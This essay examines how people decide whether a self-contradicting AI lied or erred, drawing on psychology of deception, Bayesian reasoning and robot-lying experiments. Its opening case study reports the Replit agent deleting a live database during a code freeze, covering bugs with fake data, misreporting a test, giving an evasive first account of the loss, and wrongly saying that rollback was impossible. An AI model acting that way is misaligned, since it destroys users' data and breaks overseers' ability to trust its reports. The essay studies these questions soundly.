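# How people judge whether a self-contradicting AI is lying, and what its excuses change

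## What counts as a lie, an error and an excuse

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting which words should come next. Their output is fluent and often correct, but sometimes a chatbot gives two answers that cannot both be true, or describes its own actions in a way that conflicts with what it did. The user then has to decide whether it lied or made an error. If asked, the chatbot will usually explain the failure, and may blame a mistake, a malfunction or even panic. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers on human-robot interaction have each studied parts of this judgement. Most of the evidence is indirect, because no experiment seems yet to have shown people a self-contradicting AI, varied its excuse and measured how much intent to deceive they see in it.

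### The Replit case

A case from July 2025 had all of these elements. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was trying out an AI coding agent from the California company Replit. Such an agent is a language model that can write code, run commands and change data, and then reports to its user in ordinary prose. Lemkin described the app he wanted, left the programming to the agent (programmers call this vibe coding) and posted about the results on X.

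By day four, well before the deletion, the agent was overwriting parts of the app and filling it with invented people, as Gil reported in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on July 17 that it had been "lying and being deceptive all day", covering up bugs with fake data and misreporting a software test. He had also ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent could change nothing without permission. SaaStr's own account of the incident counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

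The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Its first message about the loss did not say who was responsible. It said the database appeared to be empty, which suggested that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data" (Hackaday, 2025). Lemkin then asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes and repeated the question almost word for word (LatestLY, *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, 2025). When he asked why, one answer was that it had "panicked instead of thinking" (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*).

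Most of the later argument concerns a separate statement the agent made about rollback, a Replit function that returns an app to an earlier saved state. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of his database and that rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin got the data back anyway. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) dates his post announcing this to July 19, while LatestLY's copy is dated July 18, possibly because of time zones. On July 20 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced a separation of test databases from live ones. He added that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

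Several reports got parts of this wrong. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback and that Lemkin had lost everything. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, calls the loss permanent and says the agent fabricated data to cover up its error, although Gil and TechTarget both place the fake data before the deletion. Fast Company, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credited Replit with the recovery, but Lemkin's posts describe a rollback he carried out himself. Masad confirmed the deletion, but nearly everything known about the agent's words comes from Lemkin's screenshots, which The Register says show what "appear to be" Replit messages.

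Replit has changed its product since then, but the setting is still common. In March, Fortune (2026) described mistakes in AI-generated code as common and capable of wiping out years of work.

Lemkin did not settle whether the agent had lied about the rollback. In a post that 80 Level reproduced, he asked why Replit had "lied" (the quotation marks are his), and in the next sentence why it did not know how the feature worked. Fortune reported in July 2025 that he thought the agent had either fabricated its response or been unaware of the recovery options. The Register was also inconsistent. Its headline said the service had "told fibs galore", but the summary line that Tony Bark copied to a discussion site in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted production database* said the AI forgot it could roll back errors, which would mean it was not lying.

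### The ordinary concept of lying

Three criteria are central to most accounts of lying: the statement is false (falsity), the speaker believes it is false (untruthfulness), and the speaker intends it to deceive the listener. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, takes these criteria from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who tested them in 1981 with eight scenarios, one for each combination of met and unmet criteria.

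Untruthfulness, meaning that the speaker believes the statement is false, was the strongest predictor that people would call it a lie, and actual falsity was the weakest. In one scenario, a speaker says something she believes to be false in order to deceive, but it happens to be true. Kneer reports that 70% of participants still judged her to be lying. The question is not settled, and Kneer cites one later study that favours an objective view, on which a lie has to be false. Most findings on English-speaking adults, however, suggest that a true statement can be a lie.

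By recovering his data, Lemkin proved that the agent's statement was false, but falsity is the criterion that counts least. A contradiction likewise shows that at least one of two statements is false, but not what the speaker believed when making either one.

Philosophers also dispute the third criterion, intent to deceive, because of bald-faced lies, which are falsehoods that everyone present knows to be false. In Kneer's example, a married woman leaves the office party with a female colleague she is having an affair with, and says she is only dropping the colleague off on the way home. Everyone in the office knows about the affair, so it is hard to see whom she could hope to deceive. Some philosophers conclude that lying does not require an intent to deceive, and others conclude that she is not lying. In the studies Kneer cites, ordinary people mostly call such statements lies and also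 attribute an intent to deceive. An AI whose two incompatible answers are both visible on the screen is in a comparable position, since the user can see that at least one is false.

The words "belief" and "intention" fit software awkwardly, so Kneer uses weaker versions of both. A machine can hold information and represent a given content as true or false, which is enough for a modest kind of untruthfulness. An intention also requires something like a goal. Kneer's experiment with a lying robot receptionist examined whether people are willing to assume that a machine has such states. Whether a particular model has them is a separate factual question.

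### Four readings of one false statement

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes, on most accounts, in order to deceive. If the Replit agent lied in this sense, it had some representation of rollback as possible and told Lemkin the opposite so that he would believe it. The reports contain no direct evidence of such a representation. They also suggest no obvious purpose, since persuading a customer that his data was permanently lost would make the agent's offence look worse.

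An honest error is a false statement made without believing it false and without intent to deceive. Error is a reasonable explanation of the rollback statement. Masad's remark about the missing documents supports it, and SaaStr lists the same gap among the causes, although it also talks of deception. Error is a much weaker explanation of the earlier message that "something" had cleared the data, because the agent didn't need documents to know who had run the command. That message referred to the time since Lemkin "last logged in", so the agent may have been starting a new session without the record of the previous one available to it. Its later confession included the command, so a record existed somewhere. Whether the first message was a lie or an error depends on whether the agent had consulted that record before writing it, which is unknown.

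Some philosophers would reject both readings. Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, and so is neither reporting the facts nor hiding them. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, applies this to chatbots. It argues that a language model picks likely next words without checking them against the world, so its true statements are bullshit too, because the same process produces them. The analyst Torsten Volk described the Replit agent to TechTarget in similar terms, as a model that predicts what "sounds right". Bullshit resembles honest error in that the speaker does not believe the statement is false, but someone who makes an honest error was trying to get it right. The argument depends on the premise that nothing inside a model keeps track of truth, an empirical claim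 that the article asserts with some confidence but does not test.

The common word "hallucination" refers to a false or invented output that a language model presents as fact. It does not specify the cause, so calling an output a hallucination does not show which of these readings is correct. The Scientific American article objects to the term because a hallucinating person, such as Macbeth seeing his dagger, has senses that normally work but have failed this once, whereas a chatbot, in the article's view, never perceives anything.

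The remaining possibility is that the company deceived Lemkin. He wrote "Replit" for the agent, the platform and the firm alike, which makes this reading easy to adopt without noticing. For the company to have deceived him, people there must have known that users would receive false statements and wanted users to believe them, or at least been content to let that happen. The evidence for that is poor. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation plainly stated that a rollback reverses database changes, so the company was publishing the truth while its agent told a customer the opposite. A charge of carelessness fits better, because Replit advertised "the safest place for vibe coding" but sold an agent that could alter live data and could not consult the company's documentation.

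Carelessness of this kind may extend to the developers of the underlying models. Three OpenAI researchers and a co-author concluded in September 2025 that most mainstream evaluations reward hallucination, according to a news item excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Models Programmed To Make Stuff Up Instead of Admitting Ignorance*. If a developer trains a model to do well on tests that reward guessing, a confident wrong answer about rollback is partly the developer's doing, even though nobody meant to mislead Lemkin. The Scientific American article warns that treating the program as an agent with its own motives can draw blame away from the people who built it or chose to use it.

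### Kinds of contradiction

A contradiction here means either two outputs of one system that cannot both be true, or an output that conflicts with what the system did. The rollback statement is a doubtful case because it conflicted with what the platform could do, which makes it a self-contradiction only if the agent and the platform are one system. Clearer cases fall into four kinds, which differ in how much they reveal about what the system had represented as true.

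The simplest self-contradiction is a conflict between repeated answers. A user asks a chatbot on Monday whether rollback covers databases and is told yes, then asks again on Tuesday and is told no. A person who reversed himself overnight would owe an explanation, but a chatbot's reversal may be due to chance. Chatbots choose among several likely next words with a degree of randomness, which engineers set through a parameter called temperature, so two runs can give different answers when nothing relevant has changed.

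An answer can also conflict with its later correction. The Replit agent first reported that something had cleared the data and then that it had deleted the data itself. Who prompted the change matters here, because Lemkin's question already included what the agent then confessed. He also treated the agent harshly. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that he had it write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support staff. Other corrections are part of a model's design. OpenAI has been testing a method that makes a model produce a "confession" after a task, explaining what it did and usually admitting bad behaviour, according to a report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*. A model that works as intended under this method will sometimes contradict its own earlier answer.

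Conflicts between what an AI says and what it does arise mostly with agents, because agents leave commands, files and test results that a user can check. Examples include the software test Lemkin complained about, the message about the unexplained loss, and any assurance that a code freeze is in force from an agent that keeps editing. Because these records show what happened, a statement that conflicts with them is false. The model also has a harder time claiming it didn't know, provided it had access to the records when it wrote the statement.

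Finally, many current systems display intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contradict the answer. Suppose the displayed reasoning had noted that rollback restores databases, but the answer had told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The reports of the Replit case contain no such text, but it would have made the accusation of lying far stronger, because readers would seem to have a written record of the system's belief to compare with its answer. However, displayed reasoning may not accurately record how the model reached its answer.

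### Excuses and their neighbours

Someone making an excuse admits the fault but states a cause that reduces their responsibility for it. Three other replies to an accusation are easy to confuse with an excuse. The examples in the table are invented replies to the charge of having deleted a database.

| Reply | Admits the act? | Admits that it was wrong? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | No | Does not arise | "I did not delete the database. The records were already missing." |
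| Justification | Yes | No | "I deleted the database because it was corrupting live orders, and keeping it would have done more harm." |
| Excuse | Yes | Yes, with reduced responsibility | "I should not have deleted the database, but the system had labelled it as a test copy." |
| Apology | Yes | Yes, with full responsibility and regret | "I deleted the database against your instructions. That was my fault, and I am sorry." |

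Real messages mix apology and excuse. The Replit agent's confession took responsibility, as an apology does ("a catastrophic failure on my part"), but also offered panic as a cause, which is an excuse. Its phrase about a catastrophic error of judgement falls between the two, because it admits fault but calls it a mistake.

An error excuse blames a mistake, a malfunction or missing information, while a stress excuse blames stress, panic or pressure. If the agent had explained its rollback statement by saying that it could not see the documentation, anyone who accepted this would also have to accept that the agent did not believe the statement was false, and so did not lie. If it had said instead that it panicked, a listener could fully accept the excuse and still think that the agent had lied. People who panic do blurt out mistakes, but they also lie, and fear of the consequences is a common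 motive for lying.

In the actual case, neither excuse explained everything the agent did. The agent said it ran the command because it panicked, which doesn't explain either of its false statements. The missing documentation explains only the statement about rollback, and that excuse came from Masad, who had a product to defend.

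## How people reason from a contradiction to a lie

Suppose a builder tells a customer on Monday that her tiles have arrived, and on Wednesday that the supplier has not sent them yet. The contradiction alone does not show that he lied. The customer first has to notice it, which is easy after two days and harder after two months. She then has to rule out innocent explanations. Perhaps the tiles arrived broken and went back, or perhaps the builder meant the floor tiles on Monday and the wall tiles on Wednesday. If no innocent explanation fits, she needs to ask what he knew when he spoke and what he stood to gain. Finally, she has to decide whether her suspicion is strong enough to act on.

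Few people follow these steps in order, and a customer who already distrusts the builder may well start with the builder's motive. But psychologists have studied each step separately, nearly always with people judging other people.

### Noticing the conflict

People believe most of what they hear without considering whether it might be a lie. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Timothy Levine argues that people tell the truth unless they have a reason not to, and that listeners believe them unless something triggers suspicion. Levine considers this default of believing others useful, because communication could not function without it and most people are honest most of the time. But it leaves listeners open to deception.

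A trigger can be a known motive to lie, a suspicious manner, a warning from someone else or a statement that the listener already knows to be false. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) also counts contradictions as triggers.

Street and Masip (2015), in *The source of the truth bias*, examined how belief in a speaker changes as the speaker goes on talking. Speakers watched a film of a theft or attempted theft, then answered three questions about it, either all truthfully or all falsely. Eighty-three students watched recordings of the answers and judged after each one whether the speaker was lying. They chose "truthful" 61% of the time after one answer, 56% after two and 54% after three. The decline also appeared among students who saw the answers in reverse order, so it did not happen simply because the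 speakers became less convincing. It appeared again with eight-second clips, so extra time to think does not explain it either.

A second answer gives the judge something to compare with the first. Street and Masip asked 49 other students to rate how consistent each speaker was, then reanalysed the lie judgements from three experiments. Judges had moved about half a standard deviation further towards "lying" for speakers rated low in consistency (g = −0.51). Among judges who heard only the audio, judgements of "truthful" fell by ten percentage points for inconsistent speakers and by one point for consistent ones. Street and Masip interpret perceived inconsistency as a trigger in Levine's sense. However, they did not manipulate consistency, so the inconsistent speakers may also have aroused suspicion in other ways.

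People often disagree about whether someone's statements conflict. *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment from 2000 by Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall, in which 125 people watched three successive interrogations of the same suspect. Seventy-eight of them said they had used consistency to decide whether he was lying. Of these, 38 had found his three statements consistent and 40 inconsistent. There is presumably less room for disagreement when someone plainly says yes and then no than when they give three long accounts of the same events.

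Street's adaptive lie detector account is a rival to Levine's theory. On this account, people weigh whatever information they have by how telling they think it is, without waiting for a trigger, and reach "true" and "lie" by the same process. When they have little information, they use general rules, such as the rule that inconsistent speakers tend to be lying. Levine and Street (2024) compared the two accounts in *Lie–truth judgments* and found that they make many of the same predictions about behaviour but propose very different mental processes.

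Experiments can't easily show whether people suspect a lie on their own, because asking participants whether someone is lying prompts them to consider it. Without that prompt, Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, expects people to catch almost no lies as they happen. Laboratory results therefore mostly describe listeners who are already alert to lying, and people in ordinary conversation probably miss many contradictions.

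### Ruling out innocent readings

Two conflicting statements can both be honest. The facts may have changed in between, or the speaker may have understood the two questions differently. Ordinary remembering also produces unintended inconsistencies, according to *When does inconsistency matter* from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Researchers who compare two accounts of an event count the details that the speaker repeats, leaves out, adds or changes. Omissions and additions are normal in honest recall, and only a changed detail is a contradiction.

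Interpreting a contradiction correctly may also depend on knowing the speaker. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) gives the example that he is dyslexic and sometimes transposes things, but a listener would have to know him well, or ask, to understand why.

Attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour, offers an account of how a listener might choose between such readings. In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people look for the cause that varies with the behaviour, using three kinds of information. Consensus is whether other people behave the same way in that situation. Distinctiveness is whether this person behaves that way only in that situation. Consistency, in Kelley's sense, is whether the behaviour recurs on other occasions, not whether two statements agree.

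Suppose a witness gives two different colours for the same car. If most of the other witnesses do the same, the street lighting is probably to blame. If she is the only one, and she also contradicts herself about times and names whenever anyone asks, the cause is probably something about her. But that could be a poor memory or a dishonest character, so Kelley's three kinds of information can identify her as the cause without showing that she lied. Knowing whether her mistakes tend to favour one side in the case would help distinguish the two.

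Kelley later described a discounting principle, by which people give a possible cause less weight when another plausible cause is present. If the customer learns that the supplier recalled the first delivery of tiles, she no longer needs dishonesty to explain the builder's two statements and should suspect him less, though the recall does not prove that he was honest. Kelley also described the reverse effect, augmentation, in which a cause gains weight because the person acted despite some risk or sacrifice. A builder who volunteers that Monday's statement was wrong, knowing he may lose the job over it, looks more honest for having contradicted himself.

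### Knowledge, motive and intention

After these checks, the customer still has to work out what the builder believed. Suppose a delivery note shows that he signed for the tiles the previous Friday. Then his statement on Wednesday was false, and he had every reason to know it. Now suppose instead that the tiles never came, but his foreman told him on Monday that they had. Then his statement on Monday was an honest mistake, which he corrected on Wednesday. The builder says the same things in both cases, so the customer can't tell from the contradiction alone which one happened.

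On Levine's view, people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, so a motive makes a lie more likely. But motive alone is weak evidence, because many honest people would also gain from lying. Almost any builder who is behind schedule, for example, benefits if the customer thinks the materials are on site. A missing motive can be more informative, as with the Replit agent's statement about rollback.

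Even a speaker who knows the truth and has a motive may not have intended to deceive. Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe published a set of studies in 1997 on what people mean when they call an action intentional. Participants who rated a list of behaviours agreed just as closely whether or not the researchers gave them a definition, which suggests they already shared one. When asked to define the term, people mentioned four components: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention to perform the action, and awareness of performing it. A further study added skill, so a beginner who wants to hit the bullseye and does so by luck has not, in this sense, hit it intentionally.

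Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two preregistered replications of the rating study, with 46 and 817 participants. Agreement was again high, whether or not participants were given a definition of intentionality. The replications support the idea of a shared concept, but they did not retest its five components, which came from the later studies.

For a lie to have all the components on Malle and Knobe's list, the speaker must want the listener to believe something and expect the statement to bring this about. The speaker must also intend to make the statement, be aware of making it, and have enough skill that success would not be pure luck. The belief on the list is about what the statement will achieve. A lie also requires a separate belief that the statement is false.

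A contradiction is poor evidence for most of this. It can even count against awareness, because someone who remembered Monday's story and wanted to keep deceiving the customer would be unlikely to contradict it on Wednesday. But, as the old saying that a liar needs a good memory implies, liars also forget what they've said.

### How well inconsistency works as a sign of lying

Most people think inconsistency gives liars away. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* summarises a worldwide survey in which people often named incoherent stories as a sign of lying. Averted gaze was an even more common answer. Most respondents in 51 of 58 countries believed it was a sign of lying, although research has found that gaze is unrelated to lying. Hudson and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which 90% of laypeople who judged written statements said they had relied on consistency.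 When Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson asked 120 students to justify their judgements of pairs of suspects, the students mentioned consistency more often than any other cue. No cue in that experiment, including consistency, had much diagnostic value.

Self-reports may not show what drives a judgement, so Hudson and colleagues measured people's judgements more directly. They interviewed 17 people twice, a week apart, about a happy event from the past two years. Some described a real event and others invented one. Trained coders compared each person's two accounts and found no significant difference between liars and truth-tellers in the number of repetitions, omissions, additions or contradictions. The researchers then showed 285 people four pairs of accounts each, drawn from 16 of the interviewees, and asked them to judge each pair honest or dishonest and rate its consistency.

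The more contradictions participants thought they saw, the more likely they were to call the pair dishonest. However, their counts of contradictions did not match those of the trained coders and did not predict which accounts were lies. Participants judged 50.88% of all accounts and 65.63% of truthful accounts correctly. If half the accounts were lies, these figures imply that participants judged about 36% of the dishonest accounts and about 34% of the honest ones to be lies. Their ratings of overall consistency did predict honesty, though. Hudson and colleagues leave the question of what people mean by overall consistency to later research.

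The largest body of evidence comes from *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a set of meta-analyses that pool 257 effect sizes from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Within a single statement, liars were slightly more inconsistent than truth-tellers (g = 0.22), mainly because of contradictions, which were rare. The evidence for this difference is weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.90, meaning the data were not quite twice as probable if the difference is real as if it is not. Comparisons between separate statements by the same person strongly favoured no difference.

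Liars know that people look for inconsistency, so they prepare a story and stick to it. Truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time, and details drop out or come back. Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues likewise note in *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent* that liars can be as consistent as truth-tellers. Reconstructing an event from memory could also produce a flat contradiction, if an honest person misremembers something once and gets it right the next time.

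People are generally poor at detecting lies. Street cites the usual reference, a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, for the finding that accuracy is "only marginally above chance". Results vary so little between studies that Levine finds an accuracy of 36% hard to believe, since it would be three standard deviations below the average in that meta-analysis.

Deception researchers call agreement among a person's own statements coherence, and agreement with independent facts correspondence. Existing research suggests that correspondence is quite useful for detecting lies, while coherence is generally of little use. Judges do pay attention to correspondence. In a set of four studies, fewer of them believed guilty suspects as conflicting facts accumulated. Levine therefore advises interviewers to ignore a speaker's manner, investigate before the interview, and check whatever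 details they can.

By this standard, the record of the command that wiped Lemkin's database was better evidence than the agent's change of story. But comparing a statement with the evidence can show only that the statement is false. To conclude that it was a lie, people must also infer that the speaker knew it was false. This is easy to infer about a guilty suspect, because thieves generally know what they stole, but harder when the listener does not know what information the speaker had.

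### From suspicion to accusation

People are reluctant to accuse someone of lying, even when they suspect a lie. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, 986 people each wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. The writers could earn £2 if a reader believed the false one. In the main study, 2,040 judges each read a single statement, knowing that half of all the statements were lies, and earned £0.50 for a correct verdict.

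Of the 510 people who worked without help, only 98 (19.22%) accused the writer of lying. Forty of those accusations (40.82%) were correct, and the other 58 were against honest writers. Another 215 people did not accuse a writer who was lying. Overall, 46.47% of the verdicts were right.

The judges may have chosen not to accuse the other 81% of the writers as much out of kindness as out of trust. According to an earlier version of the study, *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023), the judges knew that an accusation would cost the writer £2. A judge who could not tell lies from truths would earn the same on average whatever she answered, so she would gain nothing by accusing the writer. The judges also had no second statement to compare with the first, so the experiment shows how people behave when no contradiction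 has made them suspicious.

Other judges had access to a lie-detection program with an accuracy of 66.86%. When it gave an unrequested verdict of "lie", 40.18% of judges made the accusation, compared with 84.91% of those who had paid £0.05 for that verdict. Judges who asked for a verdict and did not get one accused only 28.05% of the time, so a greater readiness to accuse among those who buy verdicts does not fully explain the difference. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that relying on a program can make accusers feel less accountable. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the program was better at the task than the judges were, and those who paid for its advice presumably thought so.

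In this experiment, a person bore the consequences of being called a liar. A chatbot doesn't lose money or the respect of friends when it is accused, so users may call it a liar on weaker evidence than they would want against a person.

### The inference as a calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a contradiction should count. It is simplest in terms of odds:

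odds of a lie after the contradiction = odds before × (probability of a contradiction if lying ÷ probability of a contradiction if honest)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. "Honest" here means not lying, so it includes speakers who have made an error. The figures in the following examples are illustrative.

Suppose that one speaker in ten is lying, and that liars contradict themselves 40% of the time and honest speakers 10% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 4. Among 1,000 speakers, 40 of the 100 liars and 90 of the 900 honest speakers contradict themselves. A contradiction therefore raises the probability of a lie from 10% to 40/130, or about 31%. Although liars are four times as likely to contradict themselves, more than two-thirds of contradictions come from honest speakers, because honest speakers outnumber liars nine to one.

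Now suppose honest speakers contradict themselves 27% of the time and nothing else changes. The liars still produce 40 contradictions, but the honest speakers produce 243, so the probability of a lie is 40/283, or about 14%. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as honest contradictions become more common.

| Honest speakers who contradict themselves | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lie after one contradiction |
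|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 69% |
| 10% | 4 | 31% |
| 27% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 40% | 1 | 10% |

A noisy speaker often contradicts himself for reasons unrelated to lying, such as a poor memory or, in a chatbot, randomness in word choice. A contradiction from such a speaker is only weak evidence about honesty. If honest speakers contradict themselves as often as liars do, a contradiction is no evidence at all, and the probability of a lie stays at 10%. The meta-analyses describe roughly this pattern for separate statements by the same person, so a likelihood ratio of 4 is on the high side even for human speakers.

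Noise should affect liars as well, so raising the honest rate while leaving the liars' rate at 40% is somewhat unfair. In the first example, lying can be treated as an extra source of contradictions, which makes a third of the liars who would otherwise have stayed consistent contradict themselves. If noise alone produces contradictions 27% of the time, liars would then contradict themselves about 51% of the time. The likelihood ratio becomes 1.9 and the probability of a lie about 17%, still well below 31%.

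Ruling out innocent explanations greatly raises the probability that a contradiction comes from a liar. In the first example, suppose the listener investigates and finds that the facts had changed or the questions differed in 60 of the 90 honest contradictions. If none of the liars' contradictions can be explained this way, 40 of the remaining 70, or 57%, come from liars. Random variation is harder to identify, because when a chatbot gives two different answers by chance, there is no changed fact for the user to find. An excuse from the speaker is further evidence and needs a separate update.

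More contradictions do not necessarily make a lie more likely. A listener can multiply by the likelihood ratio a second time only if the second contradiction is independent of the first, both when the speaker is lying and when he is honest. Two independent contradictions would raise the probability of a lie to 64% with a ratio of 4, but only to about 20% with the noisy speaker's ratio of 1.5. In practice, one cause, such as a misunderstood question, can produce several contradictions, and a listener who counts each of them separately will become far too confident.

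The two-way choice between lying and honesty also leaves out indifference to truth. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a speaker is a liar, a 60% chance that he is trying to be accurate and a 30% chance that he doesn't care what is true. If these kinds of speakers contradict themselves 40%, 10% and 50% of the time, respectively, then after a contradiction the probability of indifference is 60% and the probability of a lie is only 16%. So even a listener who is sure that the speaker wasn't trying to be accurate could be wrong to call him a liar.

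Whether to accuse also depends on how bad each mistake would be. At a probability of 31%, the odds are 9:4 against a lie, so an accusation makes sense only if letting a lie pass is more than 2.25 times as bad as accusing an honest speaker. For the noisy speaker, at 14%, it would have to be about six times as bad. An investor who has just lost a database might think a missed lie is that much worse, at least until he has recovered his data. He could also remove the agent's access without deciding whether it lied, since an unreliable agent should not have access to a live database in either case.

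A pattern that chance would rarely produce is much stronger evidence of lying. Suppose ten customers ask a company's chatbot whether it keeps backups, and it says no to the five who want refunds and yes to the other five. If the chatbot answered at random, with equal odds of yes and no, this split would occur about once in a thousand times. The pattern rules out chance fairly well, but it doesn't rule out every innocent cause, because something else in the wording of the refund requests might have changed the answer. Asking the question in the same words, with and without mentioning a refund, would help show whether the refund or the other wording made the difference.

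## Whether people credit an AI with intent to deceive

Most people seem willing to accept that a chatbot can lie, rather than assuming that it has no beliefs or aims and putting every false statement down to a fault. When a researcher tells them that a robot thinks one thing and says another, they call it a liar about as often as they would a person. But when they have to work out for themselves what an AI meant, they attribute its false statement to error more often than they do for a person.

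### When the robot's belief is given

Kneer tested the first situation with a vignette, a short scenario that participants read and judge. Ken is a receptionist at a London hotel. He knows that Mary, the manager, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and does not want to be disturbed. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office, but he replies, "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

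Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced AI-driven robot that could make its own decisions. Kneer also varied whether Ken's statement was true. In one version Mary was in her office, and in the other she had just gone out on errands without Ken knowing, which made his statement accidentally true. Each participant read one of the four combinations.

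Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He excluded those who failed an attention or comprehension check, answered in under ten seconds or were not native English speakers, which left 333. The participants who remained answered yes or no to whether Ken had lied, whether he had intended to deceive the guest and whether he had actually done so. They also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7.

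| Share answering yes | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

Kneer gives the percentages for lying. Those for intent follow from his regression coefficients, which also reproduce his figures for lying.

Participants judged the robot and the human almost identically when the statement was false. When it was accidentally true, the share who called the speaker a liar was 11 percentage points lower for the robot than for the human, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Only 143 people read the two versions with a true statement, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

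When the statement was true, more participants saw an intent to deceive in the human than in the robot. This difference is statistically reliable but hard to interpret. It arose mainly because participants saw that intent in the human more often when his statement was true than when it was false, while the figure for the robot fell only slightly. Nothing in the story explains why the human's intent should be more obvious when he turns out to be right, so this result needs replication.

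In the false versions, somewhat more people said that Ken had lied than said he had intended to deceive. One of Kneer's reviewers suggested that participants who saw a lie but no intent to deceive may have had in mind an "indifferent lie", told by a speaker who does not much care whether the listener believes it. Ken wanted to keep the guest away from Mary, and he would have succeeded even if the guest had doubted him but left anyway.

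Blame followed the same pattern as judgments of lying. Participants blamed Ken less when his statement was accidentally true, but they blamed the robot about as much as the human in both cases. But people do not always judge machines by human standards. Kneer cites experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which participants thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person to save four.

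These results depend heavily on the sentence in the vignette that states what Ken, the robot, thinks. That sentence rules out an honest error, such as relying on an out-of-date calendar, and even participants who doubt that robots think anything have to accept it to follow the story. The story also gives Ken a reason to mislead the guest. The experiment therefore shows that people apply their ordinary concept of lying to a machine once they accept that it has a belief, but not how often they would attribute that belief to it without being told.

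The other evidence Kneer cites on whether people attribute mental states to machines is mixed. In moral scenarios he studied with M. T. Stuart, people attributed knowledge to an AI about as readily as to a human. Most chose not to put "knowledge" in scare quotes when given the option, so they seem to have meant the word literally. But when he and E. S. Mikalonytė asked about a painting made by an AI, people would call it art but would not say that the AI had wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one.

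People may therefore attribute mental states to a machine more readily when it has done something wrong than when it has made something. If so, a user who has just lost a database is more likely than most to believe that the agent knew what it was saying.

### When people have to infer what the AI meant

Nobody tells users of real chatbots what the system thinks. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) studied a situation closer to real chatbot use in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, although their subject was irony. The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires.

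Rao and colleagues had participants read short dialogues in Chinese. In one, a person says, "I ate fried chicken all day today," and the reply is, "You ate so healthily!" Taken literally, the reply conflicts with what the person said, so whoever gave it may be joking or may have misunderstood. The researchers told 30 participants that the replies came from a human and 29 that they came from an AI companion developed in the laboratory. Both groups read the same replies, which the researchers had written in advance.

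After reading the dialogues, participants reread them and said whether each reply fitted the statement before it. They classified replies that did not fit as irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else.

| Classification of the conflicting reply | Reply attributed to a human | Reply attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 | 634 |
| Misunderstanding | 177 | 455 |
| Politeness | 102 | 40 |

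Each participant saw 40 dialogues designed to be ironic, giving about 1,200 judgements for the human and 1,160 for the AI. Based on these totals, participants put about 15% of the human's conflicting replies down to misunderstanding, compared with 39% of the AI's. Irony was still the most common reading of the AI's replies, at about 55%. When participants judged a reply ironic, they were equally likely to call it sarcastic rather than humorous whether they attributed it to the AI or to the human.

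Rao and colleagues conclude that people take a "partial" intentional stance towards AI. Their participants often thought the AI meant something other than what it said, but less often than when a human said the same words.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity in participants' brains during the first reading. Ironic replies produced a larger positive voltage than literal ones between 450 and 900 milliseconds after the key word. Earlier research links this response, called the P600, to reinterpreting a sentence. The difference between ironic and literal replies was 0.62 microvolts for the human and 0.35 for the AI. Rao and colleagues take the smaller difference as a sign that participants put less effort into working out what the AI meant.

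That interpretation is less certain than the behavioural result. Within the AI group, the P600 difference was also smaller among participants who considered AI more sincere or more trustworthy, but the researchers interpret this reduction as a sign that trust made the irony easier to understand. They therefore interpret a smaller difference as weaker attribution of intent in one comparison and easier recognition of it in the other. It is not possible to tell from the recordings alone which interpretation is right.

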